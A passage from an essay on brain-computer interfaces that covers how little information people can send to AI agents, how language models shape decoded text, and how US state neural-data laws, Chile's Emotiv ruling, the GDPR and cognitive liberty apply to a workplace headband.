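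Devices worn outside the skull are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people moved a cursor at 0.37 to 0.47 bits per second with the BCI and at 4.78 to 5.39 with a mouse, which made the mouse at least ten times faster. The study appears to have had 48 participants, judging by its statistical test. The mouse's bit rate was about half the figure Neuralink gives for a mouse, so comparing devices within a study is safer than comparing bit rates across studies.

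EEG spellers could do somewhat better. They flash groups of characters and look for the brain's response about a third of a second after the user's chosen character flashes. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that a perfect selection from 36 characters conveys 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, or more realistically 3. The maximum rate is therefore 1.7 to 3.4 bits per second, for a user who attends closely to the flashing letters. The worker's headband would have to extract whole requests from someone who is only looking at a plot.

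The table puts the text speeds on one scale by counting five characters per word and one bit per character. The figure for an average typist comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, which Zimmer (2024) described in *The New York Times*.

| Way of producing English | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink implant, typing | 40 | 3.3 |
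| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Neuralink implant, attempted speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal | 140 | 11.7 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13.3 |

For someone who cannot speak or move, communicating at 75 words a minute is an enormous gain. A healthy worker can already dictate twice as fast, and even Neuralink's goal is a little slower than talking.

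### How a language model fills the gaps

Words per minute can also overstate how much information came from the brain, because a typical text decoder also uses a language model. The decoder multiplies an estimate of how well the recorded signals fit each candidate sentence by the language model's estimate of how likely that sentence was before the signals were considered. It then outputs the sentence with the highest product.

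Suppose the worker means "delete the draft", and the signals favour "delete" over "send" by two to one. If the language model gives "send the draft" nine times the probability of "delete the draft", the combined odds are nine to two for "send", and the decoder outputs the wrong command. If the signals had favoured "delete" by fifty to one, the decoder would have output the right one. The weaker the signal, the more the output depends on the language model's probabilities. Without a language model, noise tends to produce garbled text, which the user can see is wrong, but a language model can turn the same noise into a plausible sentence.

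In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model's predictions can outweigh the neural evidence, especially when a decoder aims at meaning rather than at the movements or sounds of speech. They want researchers to test more than a decoder's accuracy, including how uncertain its output is and whether it decodes things the user did not intend to say.

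The headband is an extreme case. Suppose it conveys 0.4 bits per second, like the Brainfingers device. In the ten seconds between automatic messages, the worker would supply 4 bits, enough to choose among 16 possible messages. But a twenty-word request contains about 100 characters, or roughly 100 bits, so about 96 bits would have to come from somewhere else. Some could come from context, because few requests make sense when a worker is frowning at a badly labelled plot. Filling in the request this way can be very useful, but the worker would at most be picking a request that the AI had written.

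Researchers could measure how much the brain contributes to a decoder's output by also running the decoder on signals that carry no relevant information. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose this for decoders that reconstruct the pictures people imagine. They note that researchers have obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best. Their statistic compares the decoder's results on real and uninformative signals, and a value near zero means that the brain signals contributed almost nothing to the picture. They present it as a diagnostic that still needs validation.

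A simple version for text would be

D = (S_real − S_null)/(1 − S_null),

where S_real is the share of words the decoder gets right from real signals and S_null is the share it gets right from shuffled ones. A decoder that scores 90% with real signals and 80% with shuffled ones has a D of 0.5. It sounds excellent, but the signals fixed only half of the errors that the language model would have made without them. Researchers could also express the contribution in bits. If the language model alone gives the intended sentence a one-in-eight chance and the signals raise that to one in two, they have contributed log₂4, or 2 bits. Both methods require knowing what the person meant, so researchers would have to test the headband on set tasks before trusting it with unspoken wishes.

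### Ten bits per second

Better sensors would reduce the need for guessing. But Zheng and Meister argue that people produce only about 10 bits per second, whatever the channel. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of this rate as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second. With ten such decisions, a person can choose among about a thousand possible actions.

The paper's simplest estimate uses an expert typist, who types two words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second. The estimate ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. The paper also looks at feats of perception and memory to check that the fingers aren't the limit. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 11.8 bits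 per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

The eye's receptors, by contrast, can transmit more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people have far more to say than they can express. People could think about any one of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think about all of them at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain interface, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits per second.

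The number is less precise than it sounds. The paper's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Studies also discount predictability in different ways, which may be why the table gives 39 for speech but 13 for listening to English. A range of 5 to 50 bits per second would be a fairer summary. But a factor of five makes little difference if the goal is to keep pace with machines thousands of times faster.

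Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter for directing an AI.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, which is developing a high-capacity implant, accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he disputes the inference that a low-capacity device would be enough. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, a BCI may have to record a lot of brain activity to extract the small amount of information in a person's decision. This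 is a good argument for better electrodes, but it doesn't suggest that people would have more information to send through them.

A harder objection is that every measurement involved a task with a right answer and a person using an ordinary body. In the generally sceptical *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) accepts that there might be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. Bashkansky's 2030 scene, in which workers send mental images they could not easily describe, depends on something like it. Zheng and Meister would reply that inner images feel more detailed than they are, as the edges of the visual field do. The cube and card results also count against a much faster stream, since people took in information about as slowly as they acted on it. This evidence is indirect, though, and a good implant in a healthy volunteer would be a better test.

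### Where the bottleneck lies

Jiang separates three things that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record, how much a decoder can extract from it, and how much the person has selected and confirmed as their own message. Each can grow without the next one growing as fast. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests of its implant, 10 to 20 times what it says Neuralink and BrainGate, an academic consortium, have shown in trials. That hardware capacity is far above any rate in Zheng and Meister's table, so a healthy person would probably leave most of it unused.

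The main limit on communication therefore depends on the user and the device. A patient who can't speak is limited by a damaged body, which an implant can bypass. A worker wearing a headband is limited by the headband, which carries less information than the keyboard it is supposed to replace. Musk's argument applies only to a healthy person with an excellent implant, who would be limited mainly by their own thinking.

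The only way past the limit on confirmed messages is to skip the confirmation. A sensitive device could pick up tiredness, surprise, half-formed plans and words that someone had decided not to say, and pass it all to an AI. More than 10 bits per second might then leave the brain, but the extra information would be data about the person rather than instructions from them, like the worker's passing thought about lunch that set an agent to work. Jiang expects the rate at which people can authorise what leaves their heads to matter more as devices record more.

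Jiang doubts that writing to the brain, a possible way around slow reading and listening, could install skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of the pianist's own hands and on years of correcting errors by ear, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not transfer it. Stimulation might still speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether it could ever convey facts.

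### One person and a hundred agents

Suppose a worker directs 100 AI agents, and each agent writes 40 words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, each agent produces 200 bits per second, and the team produces 20,000. The worker produces 10, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. If an interface raised the worker's output to 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, the ratio would fall to 400 to 1. The company could then bring it back to 2,000 to 1 without any new invention by expanding the team from 100 agents to 500.

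This comparison is based on the amount of text, and much of what agents write is routine. A manager also does not have to produce as much as a whole department. Ten bits can pick one plan out of a thousand, and the agents can then spend the afternoon carrying it out. So it may be more useful to ask how many good decisions an interface would let the worker make.

If a worker takes 60 seconds to think through each request and 30 seconds to type it, an interface that makes expression three times faster cuts the total from 90 seconds to 70, so the worker can make 29% more requests. An instant interface would cut it to 60 seconds, for a gain of 50%, which is the most any interface can achieve without also speeding up the thinking. If AI capability doubles every year, it would grow by 50% in about seven months, cancelling out the worker's gain.

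This weakens the claim that merging with AI would keep people competitive. An interface could plausibly let people express their intentions faster, which would be useful in jobs where they already know what they want and lose time saying it. But it would not necessarily let them think as fast as a machine. Zheng and Meister note that in StarCraft tournaments where programs and people use the same controls, organisers still have to slow the programs down to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

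A better brain interface could help somewhat with AI alignment. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models a person who gives an AI feedback as two channels in a row, one from the person's values to a judgement and one from the judgement to the feedback. Together they can carry no more information than the narrower channel. Brain recordings could widen the second channel, but they would not help someone who hasn't yet worked out what they think of a plan, and the paper treats limited thinking capacity as often the main limit. Another difficulty is that if the decoder's language model supplies most of a request, an AI that learns from that request is partly learning from another AI's guess about what the person wants.

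The distribution claim hardly depends on bandwidth. If thinking is the bottleneck, people who refuse an implant lose little, which should reassure anyone worried about an augmented elite, but giving everyone an implant would also do little to equalise power. In the example, a perfect interface makes one worker 1.5 times as productive as another, while a worker with 500 agents has five times the workforce of a worker with 100. How widely power is spread would depend much more on who can afford the agents, and who controls them, than on who has the faster connection.

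## Mental privacy and the laws on neural data

A headband that passes on more about its wearer than they have chosen to say most directly affects their mental privacy, which is the interest in keeping others from obtaining information about one's mental states without consent. Mental privacy overlaps with two older ideas, data protection and freedom of thought, and the laws in this area often mix all three.

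Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people, on any subject. Even after someone agrees to share data, the organisation must keep it secure, use it only for stated purposes and show it to the person on request. When the worker's thought about lunch with a job candidate reaches an AI agent, the candidate may gain data protection rights against the company, although nobody has read the candidate's mind. A colleague who peeks at the worker's decoded thoughts invades the worker's mental privacy, but most data protection laws bind organisations and would not apply to the colleague.

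In 2021, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, from being punished for them and from having them impermissibly altered. Only the first of these is also a matter of privacy. For example, a worker who willingly shares a stream of decoded thoughts has given up some privacy, but an employer who fires the worker over a political opinion found in the stream could still violate freedom of thought.

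Mental privacy and data protection also differ when a decoder makes a mistake. If it wrongly reports that a worker is hostile to a manager, nobody has learned anything true about the worker's mind, so it is odd to call this a loss of mental privacy. The worker's most useful right is then the ordinary data protection right to have false information corrected.

### Decoding words that nobody meant to say

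The clearest evidence that a device can pick up private thoughts comes from an experiment that Kunz and colleagues published in *Cell* in 2025. The four participants had severe speech and movement impairments from ALS or a brainstem stroke, and had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Users of speech implants normally have to try to speak, which is tiring, so the researchers wanted to know whether silently imagining the words would work instead.

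Inner speech produced neural patterns similar to those of attempted speech but weaker, and a decoder could turn imagined sentences into text in real time. At best, it decoded 74% of the words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. The two kinds of speech also differed along what the researchers call a motor-intent dimension, which reflects whether the person is trying to move.

The team then tested whether the decoder could detect inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. In one task, participants saw a short sequence of arrows and reproduced it from memory, which people often do by repeating the directions to themselves. In another, they counted shapes of a particular colour. The decoder recovered some of the direction words in the first task and some of the numbers in the second. When participants were given open-ended prompts, such as to think of a favourite film quotation,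 the output was mostly gibberish.

The experiment shows that a machine can detect some words a person doesn't intend to share when that person is silently using a small, predictable set of words. It doesn't show that a machine can follow a person's thoughts as they wander. The experiment also used electrodes inside the brain, which pick up far more than a headband can.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. They also added a mental password to a decoder of inner speech, which stayed locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The decoder recognised the phrase more than 98% of the time.

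The password protects well against accidental disclosure, but less well against a company that wants the data. It controls when the device produces text, but the electrodes must keep recording while the device is locked so that it can detect the phrase. Anyone who kept those recordings could run a different decoder on them later. None of the laws below requires such a lock, and the worker's headband has auto-send on by default.

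### Six American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those involving brain data, but it has to apply those tests case by case, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The MIND Act, a bill that would have set one national definition of neural data and told the FTC to study the matter, has stalled in Congress, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026).

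States have acted instead, mostly by adding neural data to the "sensitive" category in existing privacy laws. In mid-2026, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, 2026) counted five states with such laws and reported that a Delaware bill was awaiting the governor's signature. He signed it on 2 September, according to *Legislative Advisories #57* (Office of the Governor of Delaware, 2026).

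| Law and start date | What counts | Do inferences count? | Consent | Who is bound | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058, August 2024 | Device-processable measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used or meant for identification | Definition doesn't mention them | Opt-in | Businesses handling data on 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data | Attorney general and district attorneys |
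| California SB 1223, January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Not if drawn from non-neural information | None in advance; a right to limit some uses | Larger businesses, including as employers | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Montana SB 163, October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology or associated with neural activity | Not if about downstream physical effects, such as pupil dilation | Express, often separate for each purpose and recipient | Entities that sell neurotechnology to consumers or handle its data | Attorney general |
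| Connecticut SB 1295, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Definition doesn't mention them | Opt-in, and processing must be reasonably necessary | Businesses handling any sensitive consumer data, with exemptions | Attorney general |
| Vermont H.814, May 2026 | No definition | No rule | No rule | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Vermont S.71, January 2028 | Neural data, as a sensitive category | People may see inferences about themselves | Opt-in, and processing must be reasonably necessary | Businesses handling data on 35,000 consumers, or sensitive data on 3,000, or selling data on 3,000 | Attorney general |
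| Delaware HB 380, January 2027 | Neural data, as a sensitive category | Yes, if used to reveal or identify a sensitive category | Opt-in, and processing must be necessary and proportionate | Businesses handling data on 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | State Department of Justice |

Small differences in wording decide which devices a law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the first four definitions by testing them on real-world scenarios. A wristband that reads electrical signals in the forearm, such as the one Meta sells for controlling its glasses, is a good test. Those signals come from muscles and the peripheral nerves that drive them. California's definition probably covers them, while Connecticut's does not. Montana's covers the peripheral nervous system but excludes motor activity, so a lawyer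 could argue either way. EEG from a headband measures brain activity and meets the basic definition in all four states.

Colorado's act classes neural data as biological data, which counts as sensitive only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. This condition could matter more than which nerves the law covers. A headband that turns brain signals into requests doesn't need to identify anyone by those signals, so its maker could argue that Colorado's extra protection never applies. That argument would fail if the headband unlocked by recognising its wearer's brainwaves.

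California's law doesn't require a business to get consent before collecting sensitive information. People can tell the business to limit its use of the information to what the service needs and a few other listed purposes, but this right applies only when the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them. Montana's rules, which are in a law on genetic testing, are much stricter. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls them the most extensive of the state laws it compares.

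Delaware's rule on inferences goes further than the others, but it probably doesn't cover every inference about a person's mental state. An inference counts as sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, 2026). Medical diagnoses are one of the listed categories, so inferring from typing patterns that a worker has depression should count. Inferring that the worker is bored probably doesn't, because boredom isn't a listed category and the inference reveals a mental state without revealing any neural data.

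### What passed in 2026

Cooley (2026), another law firm, counted nine bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of the year, including bills in Alabama, Illinois, New York and Virginia, and a California bill on monitoring employees. By the summer, Vermont's H.814 was the only one of the nine that Pluribus News had counted as enacted, and legislators had cut most of its content before passing it.

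As introduced, Vermont's H.814 defined its terms, including a term for devices that bypass conscious choice. It would have required companies to delete neural data within a set time after a person withdrew consent, and it would have let people sue. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the version the governor signed on 18 May, recognises six rights, including "mental and neural data privacy" and freedom of thought. It has no definitions, duties or penalties. A state advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to recommend definitions and further protections.

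Vermont's more useful law is S.71, a general privacy act signed on 16 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) points out that S.71 gives residents protections they can act on, such as opt-in consent, whereas H.814 attaches no mechanism to its rights. S.71 doesn't let individuals sue either. Legislators added a statement that they would consider allowing individual lawsuits if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the act. That is a sensible worry, because only the attorney general's office can enforce it.

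### Chile and the Emotiv case

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect neural data. The amendment, Law 21.383, requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate how technology is used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a physician and senator who co-sponsored the amendment, later brought the case that tested it.

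Girardi bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and chose the free licence. José Muñoz, who contributed to an amicus brief on Girardi's side, describes the terms in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and Girardi could not access them without paying for a "Pro" licence. The company kept the data even after a user deleted their account, and its privacy policy allowed sharing with third parties for purposes Girardi had not specifically approved. According to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, users also granted Emotiv a "worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence" over their brain data.

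Emotiv argued that its users had already signed consent forms, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. The Santiago appeals court ruled for the company, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in August 2023. It held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's physical and psychic integrity and his privacy by storing and commercialising his brain data. Accepting general terms was not enough, because research on the data required express consent to that use.

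The court ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it held from Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the public health institute and the customs authority to examine whether the sale of the headset and the handling of its data complied with the rules.

*Habeas Cogitationem* (Muñoz and Marinaro, 2025) calls the Emotiv ruling the world's first to recognise a right to privacy of brain data collected by a device sold directly to consumers. The precedent is important but narrow, because under Chile's civil code a judgment binds only the parties, so other Emotiv customers would have to bring their own cases. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* adds that the constitutional text does not settle which institution supervises information derived from the brain, or what remedies apply. It is hard to tell how much the new amendment affected the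 result, since Chile's constitution already protected psychic integrity and privacy, and a court could have objected to Emotiv's terms on those grounds. People who think existing rights are sufficient can therefore cite the case about as easily as people who want new ones.

### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention neural data, but it covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a recording of that person's brain activity. Organisations always need a legal basis for using such data, such as consent or a contract. Stricter rules apply to special categories, which include data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sex life, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may process these only under an exception listed in the regulation, the best known of which is explicit consent.

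Whether neural data belongs to a special category depends on what it reveals. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact also qualifies, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. On that reading, EEG that shows signs of epilepsy is health data even if the company collected it to move a cursor. A cautious company would treat all raw EEG as health data, since it can't know in advance what the recordings contain. But a decoded wish to relabel a plot is probably ordinary personal data.

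The GDPR thus protects inferences about some topics more strongly than any of the American laws, but has no special protection for mental states as such. It also has remedies that those laws lack. People can sue for compensation, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, oversees Convention 108, a binding data protection treaty. The treaty's committee has been preparing guidelines on neuroscience data. An expert paper written for the committee discusses a broad category that includes mental information from neural and other sources. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, warns against giving that paper too much weight because it is neither a committee recommendation nor an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The committee's guidelines would carry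 more authority but would also be non-binding.

### The headband at work

Suppose an employer supplies a headband that records brain signals, its maker decodes them into text, and an AI company runs the agents that receive the text. Most American states with neural-data laws define "consumer" to exclude people acting in an employment context, as Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware and Vermont's S.71 do. Under these definitions, a worker wearing the band at a desk is not a consumer, so the rules on consent mostly don't apply to any of the three companies. If the same worker buys the same band and wears it at home in Connecticut, the maker needs opt-in consent before processing any recordings.

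California is the main exception. BakerHostetler's *Colorado and California Get Ahead of Neural Data Regulation* notes that California's privacy act, unlike Colorado's, covers employees. The employer would have to tell workers what it collects and why, and workers could ask to see or delete the data. But the act doesn't forbid the employer to make the band a condition of the job. The maker and the AI company could act as service providers, which may use the data only for the purposes in their contracts, with limited exceptions such as improving their own services.

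Montana's rules appear to apply directly to the maker and the AI company, since they cover entities that collect, use or analyse neurotechnology data. The maker would need express consent, and separate consent before passing data to a third party or using it beyond the product's main purpose. In Vermont, the worker has had a right to neural data privacy since May 2026 but has no procedure for exercising that right.

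From January 2027, new duties in Delaware will cover "reports", meaning communications of personal data that a third party uses in decisions about such things as employment, insurance or housing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains that these duties protect all residents, including employees. If the maker sent the employer a monthly attention score and the employer refused a worker a promotion because of it, the employer would have to notify the worker, describe the data it relied on and offer a human review where feasible. The duties depend on the employer being a third party, so an employer that controlled the data itself and merely hired the maker to process it might avoid them.

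All three companies would have duties under the GDPR. The employer could seldom rely on the worker's consent, because regulators doubt that employees can refuse freely, so it would need another legal basis and a good reason for not using a keyboard instead. The EU's AI Act separately bans most AI systems that infer emotions at work. In Chile, the worker could follow Girardi and ask a court to protect the constitutional right, with a fair chance of getting the recordings deleted. It is less certain what would happen to the decoded text and any scores derived from it.

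None of these regimes bans the headband outright, but where they require consent, it works poorly for the device because people must usually agree to a stated purpose in advance. The worker might agree to let the band send requests to a coding agent, and then think about lunch. That thought is not a request, and the worker could not have agreed to share it before having it. A maker could write a purpose that covers everything, such as "assisting you throughout the day", but this looks a lot like the general terms that failed in Chile. The alternative is to ask before sending each thought, which would lose much of the speed that makes merger attractive.

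The definitions also leave it unclear whether decoded text is neural data. California's definition excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". When a headband's signal is weak, most of the decoded message comes from context and the language model, so the company could argue that the message was inferred mostly from non-neural information. The worker's lawyer would reply that the message would not exist without the brain signal. The statute does not specify how much of a message must come from the brain signal for it to count as neural data.

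The lists of numbers that replace text in Bashkansky's 2030 scene come directly from brain measurements, so they are more likely than text to count as neural data. If they do, a worker who used a right of access might receive a file of several million numbers that no human can read.

### Source, inference or use

Most of these difficulties come from a choice about what should trigger protection. The American neural-data laws and Chile's amendment protect data because it comes from the nervous system. Critics would instead base protection on what someone infers about a person's mind, or on how they use that inference.

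A rule based on the source of the data is practical because a company knows whether its product contains electrodes, and a regulator can check. The rule also covers recordings before anyone has decoded them, which matters because a recording that seems harmless today may reveal more as decoders improve. Another reason for the rule is that people have little control over their brain signals. Colorado's legislature cited this when it passed its act, finding that collecting neural data always involves some involuntary disclosure.

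Neural-data laws leave a gap because a company can learn about a person's mind without collecting neural data. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score rating a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version, the score comes from a wearable that records neural signals, and in the other it comes from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. The score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same, but only the first version falls under a neural-data law, so an employer could avoid the law by using the writing and posts instead.

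The second method may not work well. Horiuchi cites a study in which the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire answers, so they accounted for about 8% (0.29 squared) of the variation between people. This is a poor basis for hiring, though newer models may well do better. Employers could still reject applicants because of inaccurate estimates.

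In a 2024 paper in *Neuron*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany proposed to close the gap with a wider category, cognitive biometric data. It includes neural data and other biometric and sensor data, such as eye movements or heart rate, that can be used to infer mental states. They were mainly concerned with data collected outside medicine, where American health privacy law often doesn't apply. UNESCO's Recommendation similarly asks states to consider treating what UNESCO calls indirect neural data as sensitive, along with non-neural data that allows inferences about mental states. The *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) from EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience, lists eye tracking, heart rate monitors and facial expression analysis as sources of indirect neural data.

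Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, agrees that neural data is too small a category. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) calls protecting it necessary but "far from sufficient". His second October essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026), raises a problem for the wider categories too. It argues that if AI can combine ordinary pieces of information into sensitive ones, deciding which data is sensitive becomes nearly impossible. A category defined by what data could reveal may end up including shopping lists and keystrokes. Strict consent rules for all of that would be unworkable, and people would click through the consent requests.

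Horiuchi tries to keep an inference rule narrow. It applies only when technology produces an output, such as a score or a label, that can be linked to a person and that someone presents or treats as evidence of how that person thinks or feels, or what they intend. The rule covers a spelling assistant that builds a depression profile from someone's typing, but not a phone that uses the same typing to predict the next word. Horiuchi also avoids calling the output "mental data", because he worries that the term would make a fallible guess look like a fact about someone's mind.

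The duties then depend on a series of questions, including whether the inference is covert, whether it feeds into a major decision such as hiring, and whether the person would lose something important by refusing it. If a worker freely chose to wear a headband, continuous monitoring alone would trigger the middle of three tiers, with duties such as renewable permission and an easy way to pause. If refusing the band meant losing the job, the highest tier would apply, and the employer would have to offer an equivalent way of working without it where feasible. Secretly using the band to detect mental illness and dismissing people on that basis would be presumptively prohibited. Horiuchi presents the scheme as a proposal with empirically untested tiers.

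The scheme doesn't cover raw physiological measurements until someone sets up a process to draw mental conclusions from them, a gap that a rule based on the data's source would fill. A headband maker could store years of EEG with no declared plan to analyse it, then sell the company together with the archive. Emotiv's cloud storage would have been a borderline case.

Muñoz draws a different lesson from the Emotiv case. In an essay in The Transmitter, he argues for laws based on how data is used, partly to protect basic researchers, who now face definitions of neural data that vary from state to state. A laboratory that shares anonymised recordings to study sleep and a company that sells attention scores to insurers may hold the same kind of data, and a rule based on the data's source burdens both. Girardi's complaint supports this view to some extent, since he had bought the headset to record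 his own brain and objected to what Emotiv did with the data afterwards.

Neurotechnology companies have reasons to like rules that don't single out their products. In *Beyond neural data* (2025), Camila Pintarelli, a state attorney in São Paulo, and Thomas Oxley, who runs the brain implant company Synchron, call for protection against inferences about mental and health states across all technologies. A law that treated implants and phones alike would spare Synchron from rules that phone makers don't face. The argument may still be right, and phone makers would have the opposite incentive, to prefer rules that cover only neurotechnology.

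A use rule is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see how a company uses its data. A regulator can open a headband to check whether it records EEG, but it might take a lawsuit to find out whether a manager looked at the boredom scores before choosing whom to lay off. Supporters can respond by counting storage and sharing as uses. The rule would then apply to Emotiv, but it would also cover nearly everything a company does with data, as the GDPR already does, and researchers would lose much of the relief that Muñoz wants for them.

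The best arrangement for the headband is probably a source rule for the recordings and a use rule for what is decoded from them. The maker would have to delete raw signals soon after decoding unless the worker agreed otherwise. A regulator could check this, and the deletion would stop later decoders from extracting thoughts from old recordings. The worker could still send an agent any message. The employer could run the agents on those messages but could not use the same stream to score the worker's boredom, mood or loyalty.

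## Cognitive liberty: the right to refuse and the right to augment

Cognitive liberty means self-determination over one's own mind, including the choice of whether to wear the headband at all. Rules on deleting recordings and scoring workers help people who are already wearing it. On many accounts, cognitive liberty includes both freedom from interference with the mind, including the freedom to refuse neurotechnology, and freedom to alter one's own mind, including with neurotechnology. Advocates of merging humans with AI need the second freedom, but the writers who developed the idea of cognitive liberty disagree about including it.

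### From drugs to brain devices

Boire and Sententia developed the idea of cognitive liberty largely through arguments about drugs. They opposed both forced medication and the punishment of people who take mind-altering drugs without harming anyone, so their version included a right to refuse and a right to augment from the start. Sententia called it an update of freedom of thought for a time when others can monitor and manipulate the brain. According to Ienca and Andorno, she also argued that the US First Amendment bars the state from forcibly manipulating people's mental states.

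Bublitz later divided the idea into three parts: the liberty to change one's mind and choose the means, protection against interventions by others, and an obligation to promote cognitive liberty. Ienca and Andorno welcomed the whole concept but included only the right to refuse in their own list. In her book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), by contrast, the American legal scholar Nita Farahany includes access to neurotechnology as well as protection from it. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, she and the neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss led the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) lists cognitive liberty among its principles. It gives people a right to make voluntary decisions about neurotechnology, but it specifies only the decisions to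 refuse and withdraw.

Writers label the two sides inconsistently. *The various faces of vulnerability*, an article about offering brain interventions to criminal offenders, calls the freedom to alter one's mind the positive dimension of the right. Ienca and Andorno, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, count choosing for one's own mind without obstacles as a negative liberty, because it only requires others not to interfere. The practical difference is between a freedom to augment, which means the state may not stop the worker from buying a headband, and a claim to augmentation, which means somebody must supply one. Bublitz's third part, the obligation to promote cognitive liberty, could grow into such a claim.

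The usual case for giving cognitive liberty special status is Sententia's argument that control over one's own consciousness is necessary for almost every other freedom. This argument supports a right to refuse much better than a right to augment, because people can speak and vote freely without augmentation but not while someone else controls their thoughts.

### Freedom over the body

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed ordinary human limits, often appeal to a related idea called morphological freedom. The philosopher Max More coined the term in the 1990s. In a 2001 talk, the researcher Anders Sandberg developed it as a right to modify one's own body, which he derived from the rights to one's body and to pursue happiness. He treated it as a freedom only, so nobody has to pay for anyone else's modifications, and he thought it also protects people who want to stay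 as they are.

Some technologies involve only cognitive liberty or only morphological freedom. A magnet implanted in a fingertip changes the body but barely affects the mind. The worker's headband doesn't change the body, so morphological freedom hardly applies to it. The user of an implant that stimulates the brain would need both freedoms.

People may refuse surgery and may also choose to have it, and the legal scholar Marc Blitz thinks sovereignty over the mind arguably works the same way. If the comparison holds, the limits on bodily freedom should carry over too. In *R v BM* (2018), the English Court of Appeal held that customers' consent was no defence for a body modifier who had removed an ear and a nipple and split a tongue. The law lets adults choose surgery but limits who may perform it and for what kinds of reason.

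### Does self-alteration include merging?

The argument from cognitive liberty to merger is short:

1. Adults may alter their own minds.
2. Connecting one's brain to an AI is a way of altering one's own mind.
3. So the state needs a strong reason to forbid it.

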